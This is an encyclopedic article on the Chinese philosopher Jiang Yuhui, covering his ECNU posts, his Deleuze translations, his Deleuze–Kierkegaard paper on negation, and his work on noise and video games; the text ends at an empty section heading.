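# Jiang Yuhui (姜宇辉): career and work, from Deleuze to digital media and AI

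## Education, university posts, books and translations

Jiang Yuhui (姜宇辉, born 1976) is a Chinese philosopher from Shanghai, where he is a professor in the School of Politics and International Relations at East China Normal University (ECNU). He translated two books by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze into Chinese, one of them co-written with Félix Guattari. Much of Jiang's own work takes its concepts from Deleuze, including work on subjects Deleuze barely lived to see: digital cinema, video games, big data and artificial intelligence.

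Deleuze (1925–1995) began with studies of philosophers who were then out of fashion in France. He considered himself an empiricist and a vitalist, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilles Deleuze*; a vitalist, roughly, takes life to be a creative force that no mechanism explains. With Guattari (1930–1992), a radical psychoanalyst, he wrote *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) and *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980). Jiang's paper on AI, *AI,大数据与强度机器* ("AI, Big Data and Intensive Machine", 2024), uses Deleuze's ideas of intensity, the body without organs and the control society. Intensity is a difference of force or degree that produces change, and it disappears when someone treats it as a mere measurable quantity. The usual example is temperature. A litre of water at 20 degrees and a litre at 60 make two litres at 40 degrees, not 80, and the difference in temperature makes the heat flow.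 The body without organs, a phrase from the playwright Antonin Artaud, is a body considered apart from the fixed organisation imposed on it. It can still have organs, but not the arrangement that gives each of them its job. The control society, which Deleuze described in a short essay of 1990, governs by continuous tracking and adjustment more than by confinement. Guattari had imagined a city in which an electronic card opens every door but may fail on a given day, while a computer follows each person's position.

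### Degrees and first posts

The fullest public account of Jiang's career is Zhang Yaoqian's (2024) newspaper profile with an interview, *姜宇辉：在践行中找到人生的意义* ("Jiang Yuhui: Finding the Meaning of Life in Practice"), published in *Modern Express* on 4 August 2024. Zhang lists a master's degree from the École normale supérieure in Paris, where Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida studied, and a doctorate in philosophy from Fudan University in Shanghai, but gives no year for either degree and no thesis subject. Jiang's first monograph, a study of Deleuze, may have grown out of the doctorate, but this is a guess.

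By January 2019 Jiang was a full professor in ECNU's philosophy department. *不可触摸的伤痛* ("Untouchable Trauma"), his paper on film, lists him in that position (Jiang, 2019). It is unclear when he joined the university and at what rank.

A National Social Science Fund grant, numbered as a 2017 award, paid for Jiang's research on the aesthetic dimension of contemporary French philosophy. Another, numbered as a 2021 award, supports a study of Deleuze and Guattari's "poetics of life" (生命诗学). Jiang also acknowledged a 2021 grant from the fund's arts programme in a paper on digital film. Neither politics nor AI appears in the known project titles.

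### From the philosophy department to the politics school

Jiang was a member of ECNU's philosophy department until at least the spring of 2022, and people still describe him as one. *从末世电影到末日影像*, on films about the end of the world, and *作为真理游戏的电子游戏*, on video games and Foucault, both appeared on 15 May 2022 with that affiliation. The journal had accepted the first paper on 21 April.

Jiang first gave the politics school as his affiliation in 2023, in *相信此世* ("Belief in This World"), a paper on Deleuze and Kierkegaard in the fifth issue of that year's Sichuan University journal. He gave it again in November in *消失的影像* ("The Vanishing Image"), the paper on digital film. The journal received that manuscript on 23 May 2023, so he may already have moved by then, though authors often update their affiliation at the proof stage. He changed units at some point between the spring of 2022 and the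 autumn of 2023, but no announcement gives a more precise date.

Jiang probably moved from one unit to another, rather than staying in a unit that changed its name. East China Normal University's *杨一帆*, the staff page of his colleague Yang Yifan, places Yang in the "politics department" until February 2022 and in the "School of Politics and International Relations" from March 2022. So the university renamed or enlarged the politics unit that spring, and Jiang was still signing as a philosopher two months later.

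Jiang turned to digital media before he moved to the politics school, having written the paper on video games while still in the philosophy department. The way he listed his fields changed after the move. In November 2023 he put contemporary French philosophy first and "media politics" second. In Jiang (2025), *肯定与否定之间的电影即兴*, an essay on the film *Anora*, he put media politics first, then the politics of technology, and French philosophy last. He kept that order in March 2026 in Jiang (2026), *分身,抑或分心* ("Fragmentation or Distraction"), when he was still a professor and doctoral supervisor in the politics school.

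### Institute, magazine and public teaching

According to Zhang, Jiang also heads the politics school's teaching and research section for frontier and interdisciplinary political science, and sits on the council of China's professional committee for French philosophy. Zhang also lists him as executive deputy head (常务副院长) of ECNU's Institute of Singularity Politics (奇点政治研究院) and editor-in-chief of the Chinese edition of 《新哲人》 (*New Philosopher*), a magazine for general readers.

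The institute's name can mislead readers of Deleuze, who uses "singularity" as a technical term for what nothing else can replace. Jiang writes that term as 奇异性. The institute's name uses 奇点, the word for a singularity in physics and for the technological singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence escapes human control. The New Centre's profile of another ECNU professor uses the same English name for the institute and lists that professor as a vice dean, so Jiang has not been the only deputy. It is harder to establish what the institute does.

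"Shuguang scholar" (曙光学者, literally "dawn scholar") is an award, not a post. The scheme belongs to the Shanghai Education Development Foundation. In the 2019 film paper, Jiang acknowledged the scheme's support for a project called "Body, Speech, Image: Three Themes in Contemporary French Philosophy of Art".

Jiang certainly still holds the professorship in 2026. The latest dated evidence for his posts at the institute and the magazine is Zhang's list of August 2024. Jiang mentions neither in his author notes of 2025 and 2026, but such notes seldom cover more than rank and research fields, so the omission is only weak evidence that he has left.

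Jiang took up public teaching deliberately. He told Zhang that his early research was based on books and confined to the study. Two colleagues changed his mind, Wu Guanjun at ECNU and Lan Jiang at Nanjing University, who could make difficult texts enjoyable for students. He also estimated that perhaps 20 people read a paper, 200 come to a lecture, and 20,000 watch the lecture once it is on a video site. He has since made introductory courses for Sanlian Zhongdu, a reading and audio platform, and a series called 姜人生哲学到底. The title is a pun that replaces 将 with his surname 姜, which sounds the same, in a phrase that means roughly "philosophise life to the very end".

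Jiang said that anyone who buys such a course, listens for ten minutes and expects a cure has made a mistake, because principles are only an aid and each person has to live their own life. Zhang raised the common complaint that one can understand many principles and still live badly. Jiang replied that nobody understands many principles, because it is hard enough to digest one. He added that many people read Nietzsche on living bravely, but very few then do it. This is a reasonable defence of philosophy as practice, but it leaves open how much a series of short programmes can contribute to that practice.

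### Two monographs on the body and painting

Zhang names two monographs by Jiang. Chinese scholars usually cite 《德勒兹身体美学研究》 (*A Study of Deleuze's Aesthetics of the Body*) as a 2007 book from East China Normal University Press. They cite 《画与真》 (*Painting and Truth*), whose subtitle pairs the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty with Chinese landscape painting, as a 2013 book from Shanghai People's Publishing House. A later book, on the philosophy of sound, was new when Zhang interviewed Jiang in 2024.

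"Aesthetics" in the first title is used in Deleuze's sense, the study of sensation, and has little to do with beauty or taste. In his 1981 book on the painter Francis Bacon, Deleuze argues that a painting can act directly on the nervous system before the viewer has recognised what it depicts. He calls the body that undergoes this a body without organs. He describes sensation in terms of intensity, with forces passing through the body at different levels and deforming it.

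For Merleau-Ponty, the body is the means by which a person has a world at all, rather than one object among others. Painters such as Cézanne show how visible things take shape for a body that looks and moves, and in this sense a painting might be true without being an accurate copy. Deleuze thought this position did not go far enough. In his book on Francis Bacon, he objects that phenomenology appeals only to the *lived* body, the body as somebody experiences it, and so misses the more violent forces beneath experience.

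Jiang had written a monograph on each side of this disagreement, so he had to face the question of what happens to the person who has the experience, which he addressed directly in the 2019 film paper. He argues there that in Deleuze's theory of affect the subject is only a surface effect that arises and moves with the flow of images, and that posthumanist writers then drop the subject as out of date. He proposes returning to phenomenology, a stage he thinks historians of film philosophy tend to skip. He turns to Vivian Sobchack, who treats the viewer's body and the "film's body" as analogous and as belonging to each other, and to Laura Marks, who writes about images that seem to touch the viewer and about images that are decaying. In both he looks for a break between person and image where a subject might persist.

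Although Jiang translated Deleuze, he was not a follower of his, at least by 2019. He has also continued to write about the body. In the March 2026 paper, he discusses the body schema, a central notion in Merleau-Ponty, as a possible answer to the way consumer and digital societies turn the body into an abstract sign. He finds it inadequate because it presupposes a division between normal and pathological bodies.

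### *Proust and Signs*

Chinese citations usually date Jiang's translation of *Proust and Signs*, 《普鲁斯特与符号》, to 2008 and list Shanghai Translation Publishing House as the publisher. Deleuze's book is a study of Marcel Proust's novel *In Search of Lost Time*. Hawkins (2007), in *Saving the Past*, mentions its reputation as one of Deleuze's more accessible works and says its central questions concern love, art, memory, learning and the experience of time.

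Deleuze argues that the novel is the story of an apprenticeship in reading signs, rather than a book about memory. Social signs are empty because a greeting or an invitation merely stands in for thought and action. The signs of a loved person are deceptive because they point to a life from which the lover is shut out. Sensory signs, such as the taste of the madeleine, bring real joy but stay tied to material things. The narrator finds signs free of matter only in art, and through them he learns what the earlier ones meant. On this view, thinking starts with something outside that forces a person to think, rather than with goodwill or method.

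Deleuze's *Proust et les signes* (1964) changed a good deal after its first publication. In a foreword to the third edition, he explains that the first part concerns how signs are given off and interpreted in Proust's novel, while the other part, which he added in one block to the second edition, concerns how signs are produced and multiplied, from the point of view of the novel's composition. Sauvagnargues (2018), in *Proust According to Deleuze. An Ecology of Literature*, traces the changes across the versions of 1964, 1970 and 1976 and connects them to Deleuze's meeting with Guattari in 1969. In her account, the reader interprets in the 1964 version, but from 1970 interpretation gives way to experimentation, and the question becomes what a literary work does. By the final version, Deleuze compares Proust's narrator to a spider that sees nothing and responds only to vibrations in its web,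 and he calls this creature a body without organs.

That makes the book good preparation for translating *A Thousand Plateaus*. Its translator has to follow Deleuze from a fairly classical essay on a novelist into the vocabulary of his work with Guattari.

### *A Thousand Plateaus*

Shanghai Bookstore Press published Jiang's translation of *A Thousand Plateaus* in 2010 as 《资本主义与精神分裂：千高原》. The book is the second volume of *Capitalism and Schizophrenia*, after *Anti-Oedipus*, and is much harder to translate. Deleuze and Guattari wrote it in "plateaus" instead of chapters, dated most of them, and invited readers to read them in almost any order. They took the word from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who used it for a stretch of sustained intensity that does not build to a climax. The first plateau contrasts the rhizome, a root system in which any point can connect to any other, with the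 tree, which has a single trunk and a hierarchy of branches. Others deal with linguistics, the state, nomads and music.

In one plateau, Deleuze and Guattari discuss how to make oneself a body without organs. They warn that people who tear down all organisation at once can end up empty or dead, and they advise keeping enough of the organism to start again each morning. Another plateau is about the refrain, such as the tune a child hums when afraid in the dark, which marks out a small area of safety. This is an obvious precedent for Jiang's later interest in sound.

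Deleuze's books reached Chinese readers out of sequence. Deleuze worked out his theory of intensity in *Difference and Repetition* (1968), but the Chinese edition that Jiang cites in his Kierkegaard paper, translated by An Jing and Zhang Ziyue, dates from 2019. Readers of Jiang's 2010 translation saw the concept in use nine years before they could read its derivation in that edition.

A footnote in the same paper gives an example of how Jiang translates. Deleuze opposes a theatre of repetition to a theatre of representation, using the French word *théâtre* for both. Jiang translates the first as 戏剧, "drama", because Deleuze says that theatre is real movement, and the second as 剧场, "playhouse", with Rousseau's attack on theatricality in mind. This makes the contrast easier to see than in the French. But the sentence from Deleuze that he relies on comes from An and Zhang's translation, which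 already uses 戏剧 for *théâtre*, so it can hardly settle which word is right.

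## Jiang's reading of Deleuze: negation and belief in the world

Most readers know Deleuze as a philosopher of affirmation. His main opponent was Hegel, for whom a thing is what it is by not being everything else. Deleuze, following Nietzsche, treats negation as secondary to difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the forces Nietzsche called noble affirm themselves first and only afterwards relate to what they differ from. Anyone who finds negation at the root of Deleuze's thought therefore risks making him a Hegelian.

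The dispute is also political. In "In Praise of Negativism" (2008), the philosopher Alberto Toscano complained that readers had turned Deleuze into an apologist for the age of networks and new media. Toscano pointed out that Deleuze despised what he called the marketing of concepts, so Deleuze must have been able to say no to something. Jiang takes up this suggestion in "Belief in This World", the 2023 paper on Deleuze and Søren Kierkegaard, and asks how far Deleuze's "no" goes.

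Jiang thinks Deleuze and the Danish Christian thinker Kierkegaard (1813–1855) share a "belief in this world", Deleuze's late phrase for a restored trust in the link between people and the world. The pairing is odd because Deleuze never wrote a book about Kierkegaard and defends immanence, the view that nothing above or outside the world gives it its meaning, while Kierkegaard's God is transcendent, or beyond the world.

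### Two complaints about earlier comparisons

Jiang first objects that scholars make Kierkegaard too much like Deleuze. His chief example is Ada Jaarsma's *Kierkegaard After the Genome* (2017), which describes Kierkegaard's self as multiple, distributed and dynamic, all terms Deleuzians favour. This reading leaves out absolute negation, which breaks with the whole of what exists.

Jiang also complains that scholars get stuck on the source of each quotation and miss the deeper problem that Deleuze and Kierkegaard share. He names nobody here, but in his opening footnote he mentions an article by José Miranda Justo that goes through Deleuze's references to Kierkegaard in order, and a table of references in the appendix to Jampol-Petzinger (2022), *Deleuze, Kierkegaard and the Ethics of Selfhood*. If he means that book, the complaint is a little unfair, because its reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical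 Reviews describes it as a project for a new ethics of selfhood and refers readers who want a full account of Deleuze's borrowings to Justo. Jiang also relies on Jampol-Petzinger at one point in his argument.

### Two ways of becoming a subject

Jiang starts from *Cinema 1* (1983), where Deleuze discusses the "any-space-whatever", a space on screen no longer tied to any definite place or use, so that anything might connect with anything. German Expressionist directors created such spaces through the struggle between light and shadow, while Carl Dreyer and Robert Bresson used a character's need to choose. Drawing on Pascal and Kierkegaard, Deleuze says that in a real choice, how the person choosing lives matters more than which option they take. A fanatic, for instance, lives as if there were nothing left to decide, and the alternative is to "choose to choose".

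Jiang then asks who is choosing once Deleuze has freed the choice from religious creeds and moral rules, and whether this freedom strengthens the chooser or nearly abolishes them. He thinks *Cinema 1* is vague on this and finds the answer in *The Fold* (1988), Deleuze's book on Leibniz. There, a subject comes into being where forces gather into a point of view, and no one exists beforehand to gather them. Each book contains its half of this account, but Jiang himself joined the two halves, which were published five years apart.

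Kierkegaard can sound similar. In the *Concluding Unscientific Postscript*, becoming subjective is a task that nobody finishes, in which a person keeps swinging between the finite and the infinite. The obvious objection is Kierkegaard's belief in God, which Jiang thinks he can answer. Following Jampol-Petzinger, he says that Kierkegaard's ethics is about the capacity to choose, not the thing chosen. He adds that Kierkegaard uses "immanence" for a closed system that only refers to itself and "transcendence" for the movement that breaks out of it, and that this movement is close to what Deleuze means by "immanence".

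Deleuze seems to have been less comfortable with this. In his seminar of 31 May 1983, the year *Cinema 1* appeared, he said he was annoyed at having got stuck in the thought of choice, which he called "a religious way of thinking". He added that Nietzsche had not become caught up in it.

Jiang puts more weight on the objection that Jaarsma misses the mood of *The Sickness unto Death*, Kierkegaard's book on despair. A Deleuzian subject goes on living and creating despite any number of setbacks. Jiang compares this persistence to Spinoza's *conatus*, the effort of each thing to keep existing. Kierkegaard's despairing self, by contrast, wants to be rid of itself. It finds that everything it is came from outside, as something it merely underwent, and when it tries to begin again it finds no inner strength to draw on. For Nietzsche each moment can be a fresh start, but in Jiang's reading of Kierkegaard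 each moment is an abyss, and the old self dies repeatedly with no guarantee of rebirth.

This is a powerful description of despair, but a doubtful one of Kierkegaard's self in general. The line Jiang relies on, about despairingly not wanting to be oneself, defines one form of despair, the despair of weakness. Kierkegaard also describes a defiant form, in which a person despairingly wants to be themselves, and a cure, in which the self is willing to be itself and rests in the power that created it. Jiang also makes no use of Abraham, the hero of *Fear and Trembling*, who expects, against all reason, to get Isaac back in this life. Abraham would offer the most direct way from Kierkegaard to a belief in this world, though through faith rather than absolute negation.

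### Why subtraction is too weak

Subtraction is the best candidate for a negation of Deleuze's own, if he has one. Jiang's example is the Italian actor and director Carmelo Bene, whose theatre Deleuze discusses in the essay "One Less Manifesto". Bene cuts something out of a play, with what Deleuze considers a surgeon's precision. Deleuze sees the person on stage as an operator more than an actor. An actor recites a part from behind a mask, but an operator works directly on the voices, lights, gestures and bodies, turning one up and another down. Three things have to be cut: history, because power stands behind it; structure, because it holds back change; and constants, because they make irreplaceable things interchangeable.

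Jiang leaves out an example that Deleuze gives in the essay. Bene removes Romeo from *Romeo and Juliet*, and Mercutio, who dies early in Shakespeare, grows until he becomes the new play. The cut produces more than it takes away, which is what bothers Jiang. He observes that the vocabulary of cutting almost disappears in the second half of the essay, where Deleuze writes of "continuous variation" instead. Deleuze makes a similar shift in his essay on Bartleby, Herman Melville's clerk who answers every request with "I would prefer not to", beginning with the refusal and ending with infinite becoming. In Jiang's view, subtraction really subtracts nothing, since its effect is local and temporary and it ends in affirming life again.

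For the theory behind this, Jiang turns to Peter Hallward's *Out of This World* (2006). Deleuze holds that actual things form out of a "virtual" field of differences, which is fully real although it contains no finished things. Hallward sees one movement from the virtual to the actual and another back, and Jiang identifies subtraction with the return to the virtual. He also accepts Hallward's correction of Slavoj Žižek, who had equated subtraction with extinction, that subtraction begins and ends in an overflowing life rather than in a void, as extinction does.

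Kierkegaard's negation is closer to the void. Jiang connects it with the Danish word *Afgrund*, "abyss", and with the German philosopher Schelling's idea of a groundlessness beneath all grounds. On this reading, a person can break with themselves completely because everything comes from nothing and returns to it. Jiang relies partly on other scholars, such as Michael O'Neil Burns, for the link with Schelling. The conclusion that all things are nothing is hard to reconcile with Kierkegaard's belief in a creator.

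### Belief in this world

Jiang then looks for moments when Deleuze himself comes near the abyss, and finds a faint one in *Difference and Repetition*. Deleuze argues there that living things make a present by contracting neighbouring moments, as when separate ticks of a clock become a rhythm. This contraction can also slacken, and so Deleuze writes of fatigue. But he treats fatigue as a pause before the next contraction, and Jiang admits that Deleuze moves away from the abyss almost at once.

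The stronger case is the seventh chapter of *Cinema 2* (1985). In *Cinema 1*, Jiang says, belief in this world still fits Deleuze's affirmative theory of the subject. By the second book, something has gone wrong with both cinema and thought. Deleuze had borrowed from Spinoza the idea of a "spiritual automaton", meaning thought that links its own ideas by necessity, regardless of what their objects are like. He explained it to students in his lecture of 6 November 1984. For example, a geometer can define a circle by rotating a line around one of its ends, although no circle in nature ever arose that way. Early filmmakers hoped that self-moving images would provoke this kind of thinking in a mass audience. Deleuze told the class that the masses never became the subjects these directors had imagined, and that fascism staged the state as a rival to Hollywood.

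In *Cinema 2*, Deleuze concludes that film brings out the powerlessness of thought more than its power, and that "the link between man and the world is broken" and must become an object of belief. Jiang infers that believing in this world cannot mean trusting that it will improve, because a person must first face how intolerable it is. He also argues that the believer has discovered an inability to choose that comes before the power to choose, and so is no longer the confident chooser of *Cinema 1*. Jiang identifies this inability with absolute negation.

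The broken link, the intolerable world and the powerlessness of thought are all in Deleuze. The charge that even Eisenstein stifled the individual thinking of his audience looks like Jiang's own addition; he puts it as a question and supports it with a distinction from *Difference and Repetition*. Kierkegaard also plays a smaller part in the chapter than Jiang's argument needs. Deleuze takes the word for powerlessness, *impouvoir*, from Artaud. Jiang's last piece of evidence, a second thinker who destroys the monologue of the "I think", comes from Deleuze's account of the writer Maurice Blanchot. Jiang describes this thinker as "facing the infinite" (直面无限), which sounds like Kierkegaard before God. But the published English translation has "the presence to infinity of another thinker in the thinker", which suggests an endless series of interruptions rather than an encounter with the infinite.

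The step from powerlessness to *absolute* negation is Jiang's reconstruction, and it has two problems. First, Kierkegaard's negation was absolute because he took groundlessness to be a truth about being, which Jiang concedes Deleuze could not accept. Deleuze's negation can therefore be at most a total break in someone's thinking or experience. Second, Jiang says that this break gives the strongest opportunity for making a new self, but he had dismissed subtraction and fatigue because they prepared the next act of creation. By that standard, the powerlessness in *Cinema 2* should fail too.

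A lecture that Jiang does not cite supports his reading better than some of the passages he does cite. On 20 November 1984, in the *Seminar on Cinema and Thought*, Deleuze said that believing in this world means believing in life, and therefore in the body. He meant a tired or waiting body, not the beautiful body of Greek sculpture, and he linked it to Kierkegaard's "thorn in the flesh". So Jiang was right to suspect that Deleuze's discussions of fatigue in 1968 and belief in 1985 are connected to each other and to Kierkegaard. But Deleuze admired the sentence "As long as he has this thorn in his flesh, he can live." He called the taste for suffering secondary and the poor body of belief extremely powerful. The lecture therefore strongly supports treating weakness as a condition of belief, but offers little support for absolute negation.

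### An affirmative and a negative alternative

Thiele (2010), in *'To Believe In This World, As It Is'*, reads the same passage of *Cinema 2* as affirmation. Thiele puts most weight on the words "as it is". A person who affirms whatever has happened, including the worst, is not resigned to it, because only by affirming it can they take part in changing it. Thiele follows Deleuze in contrasting Roberto Rossellini's Joan of Arc, who has to be up in the sky before she can believe in the tatters of the world below, with Jean-Luc Godard's characters, who are given no such height. Thiele also warns against imagining each affirmation as a new beginning, since everyone has to carry on from what has already occurred. This is hard to reconcile with Jiang's clean break, and it is closer to the wording of *Cinema 2*, in which Deleuze asks people to believe in the link and never in its breaking. Antonelli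 (2013), in *Deleuze: três perspectivas sobre o niilismo*, similarly finds that throughout his career Deleuze follows each description of nihilism by inventing a way of living in response.

Andrew Culp (2016), in *Dark Deleuze*, goes further than Jiang in the other direction. Culp attacks a "canon of joy" that has made Deleuze the patron of connection and creativity just as technology companies were selling both, and wants to replace belief in this world with "hatred for this world". Without a power to refuse, Culp says, Deleuze resembles Nietzsche's donkey, which brays yes because it cannot say no. But Culp thinks Deleuze left the demand for reasons to believe incomplete, and sets out to supply its dark side, which Jiang claims was already in the text. Jiang's claim is harder to believe when a reader so eager for negativity finds it missing from these pages.

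The two also want negation for different purposes. Culp wants to destroy a world that connects everyone and everything. Jiang wants each person to go through absolute negation repeatedly and then take a place in the world, and he hopes this will bring people closer together. He ends by quoting Richard Rorty's idea that solidarity can rest on a sense of common danger instead of a common human nature, and asks whether Deleuze's thought also contains a way from vulnerability to empathy, a question he leaves for later research. Negation returns as "death intensity" in his 2024 paper on AI, and "Fragmentation or Distraction", his 2026 paper on the body and digital media, has a "negative subject" in its subtitle.

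## From Deleuze to sound and video games

Jiang had written about noise and games for years before he published the Kierkegaard paper in 2023. In the 2024 interview with Zhang, he credited Wu Guanjun and Lan Jiang with drawing him away from purely bookish research. Zhang says Jiang's interests have moved in recent years from film to games to music, all subjects tied to personal experience.

The publication dates only partly support this story. Jiang and Zheng Yan published their paper on noise, *黑噪音、白噪音与幽灵之声* ("Black Noise, White Noise and Ghostly Sound"), in the last 2016 issue of *Theoretical Studies in Literature and Art*. It appeared more than two years before the 2019 film paper and more than five years before the papers on games, so Jiang was writing about sound before most of the work that supposedly led up to it. He does not say when he met Wu and Lan, so it is unclear whether they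 influenced the noise paper.

Jiang's method also stayed bookish when he took up the new subjects. According to their subtitles, the noise paper is an ontology of noise "within the horizon of Deleuze's theory of the event", and a 2022 paper on games follows the thread of Foucault's texts. Jiang's colleagues probably influenced how he addressed the public more than what he studied. Lan's influence is more plausible in the case of games, though, because the 2022 paper directly follows another paper on games, from Lan's department, in the same journal issue.

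### Noise and the event

The noise paper came out in a conference section on "event, theory and art", which helps to explain the subtitle. Deleuze developed his theory of the event in *The Logic of Sense* (1969), borrowing from the Stoics. When a knife cuts flesh, the knife and the flesh are bodies, but "being cut" is something that becomes true of the flesh, not a third body. *效果、意义与生命* ("Effect, Sense and Life"), a Chinese article on Deleuze's book, describes the event as an incorporeal effect, different from a fact or an accident, and as a verb. It adds that for Deleuze a human life should also count as an event, a series of changes and actions instead of a static physical thing.

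Sound is a good test for this theory because a sound exists only while it is happening. In *The Fold*, Deleuze compares the event to a vibration with an infinity of harmonics, and his example is a concert. In *The Logic of Sense*, he describes how language begins. An infant is at first surrounded by the noises of bodies, then picks out a voice that seems to come from above and to mean something, though the infant cannot yet tell what. Speech comes later. On this account, language had to separate itself from noise, but the noise never quite goes away.

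People normally call a sound noise when they don't want to hear it. An ontology of noise is an account of what noise is, regardless of whether anyone dislikes it. Jiang and Zheng looked to Deleuze for such an account. Christoph Cox, Steve Goodman and Greg Hainge had already built theories of sound on his work, and Hainge's *Noise Matters* (2013) is subtitled "towards an ontology of noise".

The three sounds in Jiang and Zheng's title all have meanings elsewhere, though Jiang and Zheng may well use the terms differently. White noise contains every audible frequency at equal strength, like the hiss of a radio between stations. In this sense, it would be the closest of the three to Deleuze's idea of chaos, since it contains every possible tone but no melody. Black noise has a less settled meaning. Engineers sometimes use the name for near-silence, while the philosopher Graham Harman uses it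 for the muffled objects at the edge of a person's attention. A ghostly sound would presumably be one whose source is missing, such as a dead singer's voice on a record. "Ghost" (幽灵) is also the usual Chinese word for Derrida's spectre, which is neither properly present nor absent.

Critics usually object that theories of this kind leave out the listener. An engineer hears the crackle on an old record as a defect and a collector enjoys it, without either being wrong about the physics. Scholars of auditory culture study how people learn to listen in these different ways, and they complain that Deleuzian theorists neglect this research in favour of universal claims about sound.

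Jiang's later book on sound, which has the same main title as the paper, may be less open to the complaint. He told Zhang that most of its essays came from his own experience of sound when reading poems aloud, playing video games, watching films and listening to music, so the book at least includes a listener. His account also shows that sound and games were never really separate subjects for him.

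### "Sound is the home of being"

In the interview, Jiang sums up his philosophy of sound by altering a line from Heidegger's "Letter on Humanism" (1947). Heidegger wrote that language is the house of being, meaning that things appear as what they are within language, and that human beings live there too. Jiang replaces "language" with "sound". He says that language tends towards meaning, which is abstract and symbolic, whereas sound can carry meaning but is also material and bodily.

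He draws support from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, which distinguishes the piping of humans, of earth and of heaven. Humans blow through bamboo pipes. The earth's piping is wind in the hollows of great trees, roaring or whistling according to the shape of each hole. Heaven's piping is harder to define, but seems to be whatever lets each of these things sound in its own way. For Jiang, sound belongs to wind and water as much as to people. He finds Heidegger's sentence somewhat centred on human existence and wants to put sound back into the cosmos, where people might find a larger home. He connects this with a thesis he attributes to Deleuze, that sound is a force of the cosmos.

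Jiang also criticizes the dominance of sight in Western philosophy. To see something clearly, a person usually stands back from it and holds it still, and Jiang thinks philosophers have treated concepts the same way. He hopes sound can make philosophy flow between people, more like an atmosphere than a set of abstractions.

Jiang cites Derrida on the dominance of sight. Derrida did write about philosophy's metaphors of light, but he is better known for arguing that philosophers had trusted the *voice* too much. Speakers hear themselves as they talk, so their meaning seems fully present to them, and writing seems like a poor copy. A philosophy that promotes sound over sight could easily repeat this mistake. Jiang's best defence is that he started from noise and ghosts, which are very different from a speaker in full command of their meaning.

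Another reply comes from Heidegger, who says in *Being and Time* (1927) that people first hear the creaking wagon or the motorcycle, and that it takes a very artificial attitude to hear "pure noise". If so, a theorist reaches noise by stripping meaning away from sounds, which makes it a strange foundation. But these examples work best for familiar sounds. A bang in the night can wake someone long before they know what it was, and such a sound supports Jiang's case much better than a wagon does.

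In *The Audible Past* (2003), the historian of sound Jonathan Sterne attacks the contrast between the senses. He lists the clichés, such as that hearing immerses people while sight keeps them at a distance, or that hearing is about feeling and sight about intellect. He calls the list the "audiovisual litany" and traces it to Christian ideas about the living spirit and the dead letter. An article in Chinese on Sterne's critique, *“视听连祷”的界定及理论批判* by 康杨达琦, appeared in 2024 in the journal that had published Jiang and Zheng. Jiang's remarks to Zhang come close to the litany. They would be stronger if he claimed only that philosophers have neglected sound, which is plausible, and dropped the suggestion that hearing is by nature the more fluid and communal sense.

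Jiang told Zhang that music could help to rebuild the bonds between lonely people. Military bands also bring people together, however, and Deleuze and Guattari give reason not to expect too much comfort from music. In *A Thousand Plateaus*, which Jiang translated, they write that sound can drag people along and drop them into a black hole as easily as it can open them to the cosmos. They also point out that flags do little without trumpets, and they speak of a potential fascism in music.

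### Can a game persuade its player to see through it?

The worry about being dragged along is central to *作为真理游戏的电子游戏* ("Video Game as Game of Truth"), from May 2022. The journal's abstract page lists only ECNU's philosophy department, but Chinese citations usually attribute the paper to Jiang. He begins by observing that life is becoming more like a game. This makes games a good starting point for thinking about society, but it also raises the harder problem of how reflection within a game could persuade players to break free of its control when they are thinking inside a system designed to steer them.

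Jiang looks for an answer in Michel Foucault's idea of a game of truth, meaning the rules and practices by which something comes to count as true. Courts, laboratories and confessionals all have such rules. Foucault warned in a 1984 interview that by "game" he did not mean an amusement, so Jiang's title depends on a pun, which works in both Chinese and English. But the comparison has some basis. A video game's rules determine what counts as success, and players who accept them also accept, at least while they play, a view of what is worth doing.

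He then follows two shifts in Foucault's later work. The first is from power to governance (治理), which for Foucault means shaping the field in which people act so that they steer themselves. For example, a daily login reward encourages players to return without forcing them. Jiang picks out two elements of governance, the guidance of souls and the relation between oneself and others. The second shift is from the political game of truth to the philosophical one, which depends entirely on persuasion.

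For this Jiang goes back to the Greeks. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates distinguishes persuasion that produces belief without knowledge from persuasion that produces knowledge. An orator can win over a jury in an afternoon without teaching it anything. Jiang wants games to persuade as Socrates did, towards truth, and fears that they will settle for the sophist's persuasion towards belief. (The English abstract has "intellectual persuasion" for the second kind, which hides the point. The Chinese word, 智者, is the standard term for a sophist.)

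His first keyword, the "second navigation", also comes from Plato. Greek sailors used the phrase for rowing when the wind failed. In the *Phaedo*, Socrates says that he gave up looking at things directly, for fear of being blinded like people who stare at an eclipse, and began examining them through arguments. The image fits a player's situation because players can question the apparatus from inside the game, even though they can't step outside to see the whole of it.

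*BioShock* (2007) shows how hard this is. Its player carries out a series of polite requests over a radio, then discovers that the phrase "would you kindly" has been forcing the character to obey all along. The discovery prompts real reflection about who is in control, but the designers planned that reflection as carefully as they planned the obedience. The game then continues, and the player follows instructions from a different voice because the only alternative is to switch the game off.

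Others have reached similar conclusions in different ways. Zhu (2018), in *Computer Gameplay and the Aesthetic Practices of the Self*, also uses Foucault's late work and treats the tasks that players set themselves as a way of working on who they are. Zhu thinks players may loosen the identity that society has given them, or may train themselves to be more efficient at self-improvement. Gualeni (2022), in *Philosophical Games*, distinguishes games that approach their themes dialectically from those that do so rhetorically, which is close to Jiang's distinction. In *Something Something Soup Something*, a short game that Gualeni helped to make, players decide which of the odd dishes prepared by aliens count as soup, and usually find that they had no clear idea what soup was, much as Socrates's companions did with courage and piety. But the game is free, and its makers lose no money when players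 question the concept of soup, whereas Jiang is concerned with games whose makers would lose money if players saw through them.

The paper printed just before Jiang's, *双重凝视与潜能世界* ("Double Gaze and Potential World"), proposes a competing solution. Chinese citations usually credit it to Lan Jiang (surname Lan). Lan argues that play rests on two gazes, that of the player, who has a physical body in front of the screen, and that of the character, whose body is only virtual. At first the player's gaze controls the character's. Deeper into the game, the character's gaze becomes a repetition in Deleuze's sense, one that produces something new each time. The relation then reverses, and the virtual side begins to affect the player and opens up a space of possible worlds for them.

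Lan puts the gaze at the foundation of games, while Jiang was trying to move philosophy away from sight. They also disagree about freedom. Lan thinks it comes from going further into the game, until the player no longer simply commands. Jiang wants the player to recognise the control and break with it. Lan's account describes absorption better and matches many players' experience. But its emphasis on absorption also makes it a poor answer to Jiang, since a company that profits from absorption would want the player to go further in.

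### Dark ecology and the nightmare

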